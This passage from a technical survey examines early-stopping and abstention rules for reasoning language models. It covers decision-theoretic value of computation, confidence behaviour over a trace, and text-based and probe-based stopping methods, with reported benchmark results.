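How far apart the two boundaries should be depends on how much time or computation a check takes. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, studied a similar problem in game-playing programs. They treat each step of a program's search as a decision, like a move on the board. A step's value is the improvement it is expected to bring to the final choice, minus the value lost by spending time on it. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, describes the resulting procedure, which is to keep taking the step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then make the move that looks best.

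To apply this to a reasoning trace, let

$$V(p)=\max\bigl(0,\;p-c(1-p)\bigr)$$

be the value of stopping now and choosing the better of committing and declining. If the next step costs $k$ points and changes the probability from $p$ to $p'$, the one-step rule is to continue when

$$\mathbb E[V(p')]-V(p)>k$$

With a penalty of 1, committing at $p=0.6$ is worth 0.2 points. The check from the previous example passes with probability 0.7, which raises $p$ to 0.77 and the value of committing to 0.54. If the check fails, $p$ drops to 0.2 and declining is best, for 0 points. The expected value after the check is $0.7\times0.54=0.38$, so the check is worth running if it deducts less than 0.18 points.

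All of the gain comes from failed checks. If the model committed to the answer whatever the result, it would still earn 0.2 on average. A check that cannot change the decision has no value. Russell uses this principle to skip parts of the search in the board game Othello. In eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, his program won six and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent.

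The one-step rule fails when several steps together could change the decision but no single step can. With the same check and a penalty of 20, the model should decline at 0.6 and still decline after one pass, at 0.77. The gain from one step is therefore zero, and a model following the rule declines immediately. An alternative plan is to run up to four checks, decline at the first failure and commit after four passes. The answer is right and passes all four with probability 0.394, and it is wrong and passes all four with probability 0.010. Before any deduction for checking, the plan's expected score is $0.394-20\times0.01024=0.189$ points. It needs 2.7 checks on average, so it is worthwhile if each check deducts less than about 0.07 points.

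Long derivations can have the same kind of plateau. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and each block of reasoning deducts 0.1. If accuracy stays at 0.2 for three blocks and jumps to 0.9 after the fourth, the one-step rule stops immediately, even though completing all four blocks would add 0.7 points to the expected score and deduct only 0.4. Such plateaus may also help explain why Liu and Wang's agreement rule failed on hard problems.

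Russell and Wefald call their assumption that each step is the last one "untenable in general", although their Othello program did well with it. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that whenever the one-step rule, which makes this assumption, continues, the best possible rule continues too. With correct probabilities, the one-step rule may therefore stop too early but never too late. Stopping is certainly right if the rule would also stop at every point the reasoning could still reach.

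In a simulated choice among 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that the one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation step fell, because it quickly reached points where no single step could change the choice. A rule that looked any number of steps ahead, but only at one option at a time, did much better. They also tested a value-based stopping rule in Go, where the program saved unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulated games per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the standard method.

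The full definition of the value of computation avoids the plateau problem. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that this definition assumes the reasoner continues in the best possible way after the next step, and subtracts a penalty for all the steps this takes. But the exact value is usually intractable, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021).

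However, Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of steps under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each step subtracts from the score. In the example with a penalty of 20, an oracle that revealed whether the answer was right would raise the expected score from 0 to 0.6. If each check subtracts 0.05 points, the best rule runs at most 12 checks on average.

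Developers still use this framework. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, whose steps include reasoning, calling tools and verifying results. A step can also be another sampled answer (see "Stopping when answers are sampled repeatedly"). For a reasoning trace, the tokens used are easy to count, but estimating the expected gain requires predicting how the rest of the trace will go.

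### Declining partway through a trace

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a probe on the model's hidden states to estimate, after each token, the probability that the finished response will be correct. The model declines as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold $r$. The estimate covers the whole remaining response, so a temporary plateau doesn't reduce it.

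In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns $r$. This is equivalent to the penalty scheme with $r=c/(1+c)$, because adding $c$ to the earlier scores and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $c/(1+c)$ for declining. A penalty of 1 therefore corresponds to $r=0.5$.

With perfect estimates, the rule scores at least as well as never declining, and at least as well as deciding from the question alone. Davidov and colleagues' proof does not always extend to a comparison with a single decision at a later, fixed token, because a response that looks unlikely to succeed now may recover. Suppose declining earns 0.3 and the current chance of success is 0.25, but the next paragraph will move it to either 0.05 or 0.45 with equal probability. If the model waits, it can decline in the bad case and finish in the good one, for an average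 of $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.45=0.375$, compared with 0.3 for declining now. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting", and their threshold rule does not account for it.

The rule nevertheless did well on OlympiadBench. Qwen2.5 gets 43% of the problems right when it answers everything. When the rule declined 90% of the questions, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. For Phi-3, which gets 16% right when it answers everything, the figures were 64% and 34%. Declining 90% of questions is an extreme setting, and both models are small and write much shorter solutions than current reasoning models.

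Davidov and colleagues' scoring includes no penalty for using tokens, so their rule never commits early and only declines or lets the response run to its end. ThinkBrake and the agreement rules in the previous section can commit early but never decline. A rule for all three options needs separate estimates of whether the current answer is right and how much further reasoning would improve the decision.

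### Why good reasoning raises confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence stays the same or rises on average as it reasons, so a rise in confidence does not by itself show that the added confidence is unjustified.

Let $q_t(a)$ be the probability that answer $a$ is correct, given everything the reasoner has worked out by step $t$. The next step may raise or lower this probability, but the expected change is zero:

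$$\mathbb E[q_{t+1}(a)]=q_t(a)$$

If the reasoner could predict a rise, it should already have raised the probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Confidence in the current best answer behaves differently, because the reasoner can switch answers:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_a q_{t+1}(a)\Bigr]\ \ge\ \max_a\mathbb E[q_{t+1}(a)]=\max_a q_t(a)$$

If the reasoner never switched answers, its expected confidence would stay the same. It switches only when another answer becomes more probable, so switching can only raise its expected confidence.

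The earlier check illustrates this if there are two possible answers, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. If A passes, which happens with probability 0.7, its probability rises to 0.77. If A fails, its probability falls to 0.2 and B becomes the best answer at 0.8. Expected confidence in the best answer rises from 0.60 to $0.7\times0.771+0.3\times0.8=0.78$, while expected confidence in A stays at $0.7\times0.771+0.3\times0.2=0.60$.

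Accuracy rises by the same amount as mean confidence, because the best answer is correct with probability $\max_a q_t(a)$ at every step. Both are 0.60 before the check and 0.78 after it, so the overconfidence gap is zero both times. If confidence had risen to 0.90 with the same accuracy, the gap would have been 0.12. Rising confidence is therefore a sign of inflation only if the gap widens.

This result holds on average, so confidence can still fall in a single trace. It also requires the reasoner to use everything it has worked out so far. A model whose confidence merely matches its accuracy at every length could still replace good answers with bad ones, and its confidence and accuracy would then both fall.

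He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test language models against the first equation. They follow the model's belief in a fixed claim, such as whether an event will happen, from the start of its reasoning to the end. A separate judge model reads the text and rates the belief from 0 to 1. They then fit a line to the changes:

$$b_{\text{end}}-b_{\text{start}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon$$

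The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero if the starting belief doesn't predict how the belief will change. With a slope of 0.2, a belief that starts 0.5 higher gains 0.1 more on average. He et al. found mostly positive slopes across several model families on forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. The models tended to move further toward the side they already favored. In forecasting, where the outcomes are known, higher slopes were associated with less accurate predictions, as measured by Brier scores.

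The judge's errors could affect these results, but random errors in rating the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain a positive slope. The score can't detect a uniform rise in belief. If every belief rose by 0.1, the intercept $\beta_0$ would absorb the rise and the slope would still be zero. Detecting this inflation requires comparing confidence with correct answers.

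### Compute, threshold and penalty together

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) varied the amount of reasoning, the confidence threshold and the penalty in a single experiment. They gave the 30 problems of AIME 2024 to two open models with 32 billion parameters each, s1-32B and R1-32B (a smaller model from the DeepSeek-R1 family). The reasoning budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model tried to finish early, the researchers replaced its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait". When the budget ran out, they inserted the marker and took the answer.

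They measured confidence as the probability of the answer tokens. All the answers have three digits, so no correction for length was necessary. The model answered if its confidence was above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise declined. A correct answer earned 1 point and declining earned 0, with three penalties for mistakes:

| Setting | Points for a wrong answer | Threshold for a calibrated model |
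|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0 | 0 |
| Jeopardy | −1 | 0.5 |
| High stakes | −20 | 0.952 |

When the models answered everything, accuracy rose steadily with the budget. At the 0.95 threshold, they answered few questions on small budgets, but very accurately. With larger budgets they answered more questions, sometimes less accurately. Jurayj and colleagues attribute this drop to the models answering more questions, not to worse reasoning. As evidence, they show that R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even as the number of correct answers grew.

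Whether this kind of drop matters depends on the penalty for wrong answers. In an invented example, a model with a small budget answers 5 of 30 questions, all correctly. With a large budget, it answers 20 and gets 17 right, so the accuracy of the answers it gives falls from 100% to 85%. Its score rises from 5 to 14 points in the Jeopardy setting but falls from 5 to −43 in the high-stakes setting.

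R1-32B and s1-32B scored about the same in the exam setting. In the Jeopardy setting, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores compared with answering everything, and R1-32B scored well above s1-32B on larger budgets. R1-32B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, an advantage that does not show when a model has to answer every question. Jurayj and colleagues do not claim that 0.95 is the best threshold. If confidence were calibrated, the best threshold in the Jeopardy setting would be 0.5.

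With only 30 problems, a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between budgets mean little. The experiment also used fixed budgets instead of letting the models decide when to stop. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that it did not penalize token use, so a user cannot determine from the scores alone how long the model should reason. In the invented example, the larger budget gains 9 points over 30 questions in the Jeopardy setting, which would justify the extra reasoning only if the penalty for it were less than 0.3 points per question.

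## Stopping signals in the written output

Many stopping rules need only the text of a trace or its token probabilities. At a checkpoint, the software pauses the model, takes a reading, and either ends the trace or discards the reading and lets the model continue. The reading can show that the answer or the text has stopped changing (stability), that the model gives its current answer a high probability (confidence), or that the model rates its reasoning as complete (judged sufficiency).

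Checkpoints come at fixed intervals or at words where the reasoning tends to change direction. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point in each Qwen3-32B trace where the model could already give the correct answer. Words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" often came right after that point.

### Agreement between provisional answers

Dynasor-CoT, a rule by Fu and colleagues, prompts the model for a provisional answer at fixed token intervals and stops after three matching answers in a row. It uses only the model's text output, and each check requires the model to generate one short answer. The rule tends to stop late. At the checkpoints in the ages problem, it would have stopped only 36 tokens before the end of the trace.

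*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynasor-CoT on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.6%, but the rule saved only 13.7% of the tokens on average and 4.5% on AIME 2024. With QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, responses on AIME 2024 became 3% longer and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Liu and Wang's agreement rule, which checked after every sentence, did far more damage on hard problems. The spacing of the checkpoints may explain part of the difference. Two provisional answers one sentence apart come from almost the same trace, so the second is nearly a copy of the first. More reasoning between checkpoints gives the answer more chance to change.

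Agreement between checkpoints is stronger evidence that an answer is right when a wrong answer would have been more likely to change. Suppose a provisional answer is right with probability 0.6, and a right answer stays the same at the next checkpoint with probability 0.98. If a wrong answer stays the same with probability 0.5, two further matches multiply the odds by $(0.98/0.5)^2=3.84$ and raise the probability that the answer is right to 0.85. If a wrong answer stays the same with probability 0.9, the same two matches raise it only to 0.64, and a wrong answer that never changes always passes the rule.

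Some wrong answers persist even when a model redoes part of its reasoning. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-14B had reached a wrong answer and kept only the first 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. They then let the model continue from there, typically with room for at least 24,000 more tokens. The model reached the right answer in 27% to 38% of cases but returned to its original wrong answer in 37% to 51%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with ten options each, it returned to the same wrong option about half the time.

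### Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker

A rule can also detect stability without asking for an answer. EAT, short for "entropy after" the end-of-thinking marker, appends the marker at each checkpoint and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy $H_t$ is zero if a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. EAT then tracks a moving average $m_t$ and a moving variance $s_t$. In their usual form, these are

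$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha H_t,\qquad s_t=(1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}+\alpha\,(H_t-m_t)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old readings fade. Reasoning ends when $s_t$ falls below a threshold. For example, let $\alpha=0.2$, with a current average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Another reading of 0.5 lowers the variance to 0.032, while a jump to 1.5 raises it to 0.16 and postpones the stop.

The entropy typically falls as the model reasons and levels off at about the point where accuracy does. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT saved 12% to 22% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Each check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. A smaller model can also supply the entropy. One with 1.5 billion parameters worked for Llama 70B, and a local one with 4 billion worked for Claude 3.7. But the smaller model has to read the reasoning trace, which commercial services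 now largely withhold.

The variance falls whenever the entropy settles, even at a high level. EAT can therefore stop a model that is stuck and still unsure. This saves tokens on a question the model can't answer, but the rule will equally stop a model whose entropy has levelled off before it finds the solution. Deciding whether to decline to answer would also require checking the level of the entropy.

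### Repetition in the text

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop When Enough*, look for repetition in the trace. Their rule, REFRAIN, splits the trace into steps at blank lines and stops after step $n$ if three conditions hold:

- An earlier step contains a phrase such as "the answer is".
- Step $n$ contains a term that signals a check, a change of strategy, uncertainty or a revision.
- Step $n$ closely resembles an earlier step.

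To measure resemblance, a small language model turns each step into a vector $e$, and REFRAIN takes the highest cosine similarity with any earlier step:

$$\phi_n=\max_{j<n}\cos(e_n,e_j)\ \ge\ \tau$$

REFRAIN adjusts the threshold $\tau$ as it works through a series of questions. It tries several values and comes to favor those with the highest recent reward,

$$R=\text{Score}-\lambda\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

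where Score is the length-corrected probability of the answer, $L$ is the number of tokens used, $\bar L$ is its running average and $\lambda$ is the weight on length. This requires no labelled data, and the model doesn't have to produce any provisional answers.

With Qwen3-8B, REFRAIN saved 39% of the tokens on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.2%. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, it saved 54% and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.1% with 21.5% fewer tokens. But Xiang and colleagues measured 60.1% for the same model with full reasoning, so the gain is no larger than the difference between the two groups' baselines.

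A recheck often begins by restating the step it examines, so REFRAIN may end the trace just before the model finds a mistake. The reward also uses the model's confidence in place of an answer key, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a confident right one. If a model is overconfident after short traces, the adjustments will push the threshold toward stopping early.

### Confidence in a provisional answer

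DEER, the rule that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the probability of the answer. When the model writes "Wait", the software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a provisional answer of $n$ tokens, and the software computes the geometric mean of the highest probability at each position:

$$C=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_v P_i(v)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

If $C$ is above 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise the software deletes the provisional answer, and the model continues from the "Wait".

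The idea came from a pilot study in which about 75% of questions had a point where stopping produced the correct answer, and 36.7% of questions had one in the first half of the trace. In the main tests, DEER cut Qwen3-14B's token use by 42.9% and raised its average accuracy from 82.8% to 83.7%. The change in accuracy varied widely by benchmark. It rose from 70.0% to 76.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 but fell from 60.1% to 57.6% on GPQA, where DEER used 60% fewer tokens.

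Each check requires the model to write a complete provisional answer, which is short for a mathematics problem but long for a program. In timings by Xiang and colleagues, DEER shortened traces on MATH-500 by 42% but raised the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. On AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, the time rose from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds. Yang and colleagues designed a way to evaluate the provisional answer while the model continues reasoning, so the delay depends on the implementation.

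A long answer can also pass the threshold even if one of its tokens is uncertain. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 1 and the other has probability 0.6, then $C=0.6^{1/10}=0.9502$. DEER would accept this answer, although its overall probability is only 0.6.

Confidence can also be high simply because the trace has just stated an answer. Carlon and colleagues compared complete low- or medium-effort traces from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, with high-effort traces on the same questions, cut off at the same length. When the answer was wrong, the models gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80% to 100% of cases after a complete trace, but in only 0.3% to 25% after a cut-off trace. DEER measures confidence at "Wait", which often follows a candidate answer, so it may measure confidence when it is least informative.

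### The model's rating of its own reasoning

DTSR, the rule by Xiang and colleagues, uses a rating instead of an answer to decide when to stop. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software puts the question and the trace so far into a new prompt, and the model rates from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. These checks are at least 64 tokens apart, and the software stops the trace only if the score is 100. Lower thresholds hurt accuracy on MATH-500, so the model evidently often gives incomplete reasoning a high score.

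The averages over five mathematics and science benchmarks were:

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9%, 6,510 tokens | 79.3%, 4,532 tokens | 81.0%, 4,428 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4%, 5,761 tokens | 83.0%, 4,367 tokens | 84.8%, 3,748 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7%, 5,638 tokens | 83.1%, 4,318 tokens | 84.6%, 4,010 tokens |

For each check, the model has to read the whole trace in the new prompt, but it writes only a number. DTSR took 1.9 seconds per question on MATH-500, compared with 3.1 seconds for full reasoning. DTSR also works when there is no short answer to extract. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it more than halved the length with a small loss of accuracy.

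DTSR's weakness is that the same model does the reasoning and rates it. If the model misread the question while reasoning, it will probably misread it again while rating and miss the error, as the model did when checking its own work in the lemon-tree problem.

### Provisional answers as a measurement

Agreement rules and DEER both rely on a provisional answer to show what the model has worked out so far. That answer depends on the trace. When Carlon and colleagues replaced part of a trace with an equally long piece from another question, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points. With the real traces, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, compared with 76.8% after full reasoning.

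At the end of a trace, researchers can compare the forced answer with the one the model gave by itself. Carlon and colleagues found that the two matched in 98.3% to 100% of cases. Researchers can't make this comparison for an unfinished trace, because the model has not yet given an answer by itself.

A forced answer can also understate what a model could do with the same number of tokens. At medium effort, gpt-oss-120b got 68.5% of GPQA questions right. When its high-effort reasoning was cut off on each question at the length of the medium-effort trace, it got 44.9%. This comparison favors medium effort, because the cutoffs are where the medium-effort reasoning ended on its own. Still, a model that is exploring several approaches at token 500 may be less ready to answer than one that is about to finish. Telling Qwen3-14B in advance that its reasoning would stop after exactly 512 tokens helped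 only a little, raising its accuracy at that point on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 61.3%.

The wording of the request had little effect in these experiments. Carlon and colleagues ended Qwen3-14B's traces with a remark about limited time, a paraphrase of that remark, or the marker alone. Their estimates of how much a prompt for shorter reasoning changes accuracy differed by at most one point across the three endings. Mentioning a token limit only when asking for the answer lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.9 points after 512 tokens, although the 95% interval reached zero. In three similar tests, the change was half a point or less.

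All of these questions were multiple choice, and the model only had to pick a letter. Free-form answers leave more room for differences. Two research groups ran their own versions of DEER on Qwen3-8B and got very different results:

| Benchmark | Tested by | Full reasoning | DEER | Tokens used, as a share of full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Xiang and colleagues | 96.0% | 95.1% | 44% |
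| GSM8K | Sun and colleagues | 94.2% | 67.3% | 24% |
| MATH-500 | Xiang and colleagues | 94.4% | 93.4% | 50% |
| MATH-500 | Sun and colleagues | 91.4% | 51.2% | 16% |
| GPQA | Xiang and colleagues | 60.1% | 57.1% | 94% |
| GPQA | Sun and colleagues | 53.5% | 31.8% | 21% |

Sun and colleagues' version stopped much earlier. On MATH-500, it scored below the 82.2% that the same model got with no reasoning. A good stopping rule should not do that, so the implementation probably made the model overconfident early on or failed to extract its answers properly. With gpt-oss-20B, their version scored 15.7% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which also suggests that answers were lost or unreadable. On MATH-500, however, gpt-oss-20B scored 83.2% with DEER and 80.8% without it. Results for this kind of rule evidently apply only to the prompt, answer extraction method and model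 tested.

Yang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B sometimes continues to reason after the marker is inserted. When they prompted it to skip its reasoning, it still used 94% as many tokens as usual.

### Confidence early and late in a trace

A rule can also use the model's confidence while it writes the trace, without asking for an answer. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, compute a confidence value for each token $i$ from the 20 most likely candidates:

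$$c_i=-\frac1{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P_i(j)$$

If one candidate takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very small probabilities and the value is high. The researchers trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict from this series of numbers alone, without the question or the text, whether the final answer is correct. They drew 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark and kept the test questions separate from the training questions. The traces in the main experiments came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

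To find out which parts of the trace hold the information, Liu and colleagues gave the network one 64-token window at a time. On GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, the network generally separated right from wrong answers better, as measured by AUROC, when the window was closer to the end. It also did better with longer stretches of the trace, counted back from the end, up to the maximum of 2,048 tokens.

This is a problem for early stopping, because confidence is least informative at the start, where stopping would save the most tokens. A stopping rule also has no information about how far away the end is. The last windows may be informative partly because the model is already writing up its result.

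Changes in confidence over a trace provide information beyond its level. NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than the average confidence over the final stretch at every length Liu and colleagues tried. For example, a steady rise and a late recovery can have the same average, but a network given the whole series can distinguish them. NeuralConf needs labelled traces for training, and Liu and colleagues used it to score finished traces. Using it to stop unfinished ones would require training and testing it on incomplete series.

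### Trace length as a confidence signal

Long traces are more often wrong than short ones, so length can serve as a confidence signal, and measuring it takes no extra computation. Devic and colleagues (2026) found that length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models but only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, which have not had reasoning training. They attributed the difference to that training.

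Althoubi (2026) disputes this explanation in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking on and off, and from four models in other families. The results matched those of Devic and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about equally well with thinking on and off. The AUROC reached 0.965 on one benchmark, and the strongest result came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that the answer format, not the training, explains the difference.

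The on/off comparison shows that the signal doesn't require a thinking trace, but it cannot settle the dispute alone. Both modes of Qwen3 use the same weights, so the model has had reasoning training even when thinking is off. The strong result from the model without reasoning training is better evidence against Devic and colleagues' explanation, but that model also differs from Qwen3 in many other ways. Althoubi grades by exact match, which rules out the possibility that length looks informative only because the grader favors short responses.

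Long traces may predict mistakes because hard questions cause both. In that case, length measures the difficulty of the question, and cutting a trace short would not make its answer more likely to be right.

In figures from Carlon and colleagues, the traces that exceeded a static budget deserved less confidence but also had the most to gain from continuing. Of Qwen3-14B's traces on 198 GPQA questions, 37 were still running after 8,192 tokens. The model's reported accuracies imply that 66% of the finished traces had the right answer, while only 49% of the 37 long ones eventually would, so length was a useful warning. But when the researchers forced an answer at 8,192 tokens, only 11 of the 37 were right, compared with 18 after full reasoning.

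## Stopping signals inside the network

A hidden-state probe can check a model's activations for signs that the reasoning is finished. Each check is quick and, unlike asking the model for a provisional answer, doesn't interrupt the reasoning trace.

### Building a probe

Anyone building a probe has to choose which layers and tokens to read and what to predict from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built theirs in four steps:

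1. They collected traces on up to 1,000 training questions per dataset and split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively".
2. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the candidate answer from each piece and compared it with the answer key.
3. They recorded the last layer's activation vector $h$ at the final token of each piece.
4. They trained a small network to predict from $h$ whether the candidate answer was correct.

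The network's output is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(w_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1)+b_2\bigr)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\lambda\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

with $y_i=1$ for a correct answer. For many models and datasets, a plain linear classifier was good enough.

The factor $\lambda$ compensates for unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. In one model's traces on MATH, a set of competition problems, 77% of the candidates were correct, so a probe could do fairly well by always predicting "correct". A smaller $\lambda$ discourages this, but the probe's scores are then no longer probabilities of being correct, though they can still rank answers. For example, if 80% of answers are right and the activations contain no useful information, an unweighted probe learns to output 0.8, while one that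 gives both classes equal total weight learns to output 0.5.

During generation, the software applies the probe at the chosen tokens and ends the trace when the output passes a threshold.

### What different labels detect

Researchers have trained probes on labels that sound similar but differ. Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, cut traces at "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively", ask for a provisional answer at each cut, and record whether it is correct. Their probe predicts whether stopping at that word would give the right answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predict which option the model will eventually choose, right or wrong. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, detect whether the model's eventual answer has already appeared in the trace.

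In the lemon-tree problem, the model settled on 12 years, although the natural answer is 13. In other traces, a model reaches the right answer and later abandons it. Perfect versions of the four probes would handle these cases differently:

| Probe | What it predicts | Model has settled on a wrong answer | Model has a right answer that it will abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | This candidate is correct | Continue | Stop |
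| LYNX | Stopping here gives the right answer | Continue | Stop |
| Reasoning Theater | The model's eventual answer | Stop with the wrong answer | Stop with the later, wrong answer |
| TERMINATOR | The eventual answer has appeared | Stop with the wrong answer | Continue until the wrong answer appears |

A perfect probe for correctness could make a model more accurate than full reasoning does. But it would never stop on questions the model can't solve, which often have the longest traces. A perfect probe for the model's eventual answer would save tokens on every question, but it could only match the accuracy of full reasoning. Training this second probe requires no answer key, because the labels come from finished traces.

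Nagle and colleagues retrained both kinds of probe for Thought Calibration (see "Stopping rules with a bound on errors"). On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% with 82% of the tokens when using the correctness probe, and 43.1% with 55% of the tokens when using the probe for agreement with the final answer.

### Probes for correctness

On MATH, the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had an AUROC of 0.84 and an expected calibration error of 0.03. They describe their probes in general as having a calibration error below 0.1, but it reached 0.14 for one model on AIME. The probes also did worse on new kinds of questions. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE, for the same Llama model:

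| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probe trained on MATH still ranks AIME answers fairly well, but its calibration error is about nine times as high as on MATH. One likely reason is that only 35% of the candidate answers in the AIME data are correct, so a probe trained on easier problems overestimates how often answers are right. A threshold tuned on MATH would then stop the model too readily on AIME, where mistakes are most common.

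To test early stopping, Zhang and colleagues went through finished MATH traces and took the first candidate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% with 19% fewer tokens, and at 0.85 it was 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of candidates and used a similar number of tokens. The model never had to write an answer after stopping early, so the results show that the stopping points were good but don't include any errors it might make when writing its final answer.

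LYNX stops the model during generation. Its probe reads two middle layers and the last layer whenever the model writes one of the three cue words. In one example, the model was asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model restated the problem and wrote "Hmm", where the probe's score was 0.84, too low to stop. It then worked out that 2 + 1 = 3 and wrote "Wait". The score was now close to 1, so LYNX ended the trace. This shortened the response from 1,105 tokens, mostly rechecks of the sum, to 258.

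Akgül and colleagues trained one probe per model on MATH and used it unchanged on other benchmarks. A setting $c$ controls how cautious the rule is. For QwQ-32B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | $c=0.95$ | $c=0.80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7%, 26% fewer tokens | 90.4%, 45% fewer |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8%, 22% fewer | 87.0%, 36% fewer |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3%, 19% fewer | 50.0%, 33% fewer |
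| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9%, 25% fewer | 84.9%, 46% fewer |

The probe transferred well to everyday questions but not to the hardest mathematics, where $c=0.80$ lost 6 of the 21 problems that full reasoning solved. The abstract's claim that LYNX keeps baseline accuracy on AIME 2024 with less than half the tokens is true only of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 7 of the 30 problems either way. Its full responses averaged more than 13,000 tokens, about the maximum length, so most probably hit the limit and lost little by stopping sooner.

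In these results, a higher $c$ makes the rule more cautious, as Akgül and colleagues intend, but their printed formula would make it less cautious. Under that formula, the model stops when $1-p$ is at most the $c$-quantile of $1-p$ at cues where stopping was safe, so raising $c$ raises the limit and permits more stops. The experiments must have used a different rule, which matters for the error guarantee they attach to $c$.

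### Predicting the eventual answer

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions with four options. Their probe combines the activations of all tokens so far. In a simple version of this design, the probe learns a vector $q$ that determines how much weight $a_i$ each token receives:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot h_j)},\qquad z=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

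A linear classifier then turns $z$ into a probability for each option. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad exam benchmark MMLU, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. Without pooling, a linear probe on single tokens was only 32% accurate, barely above chance.

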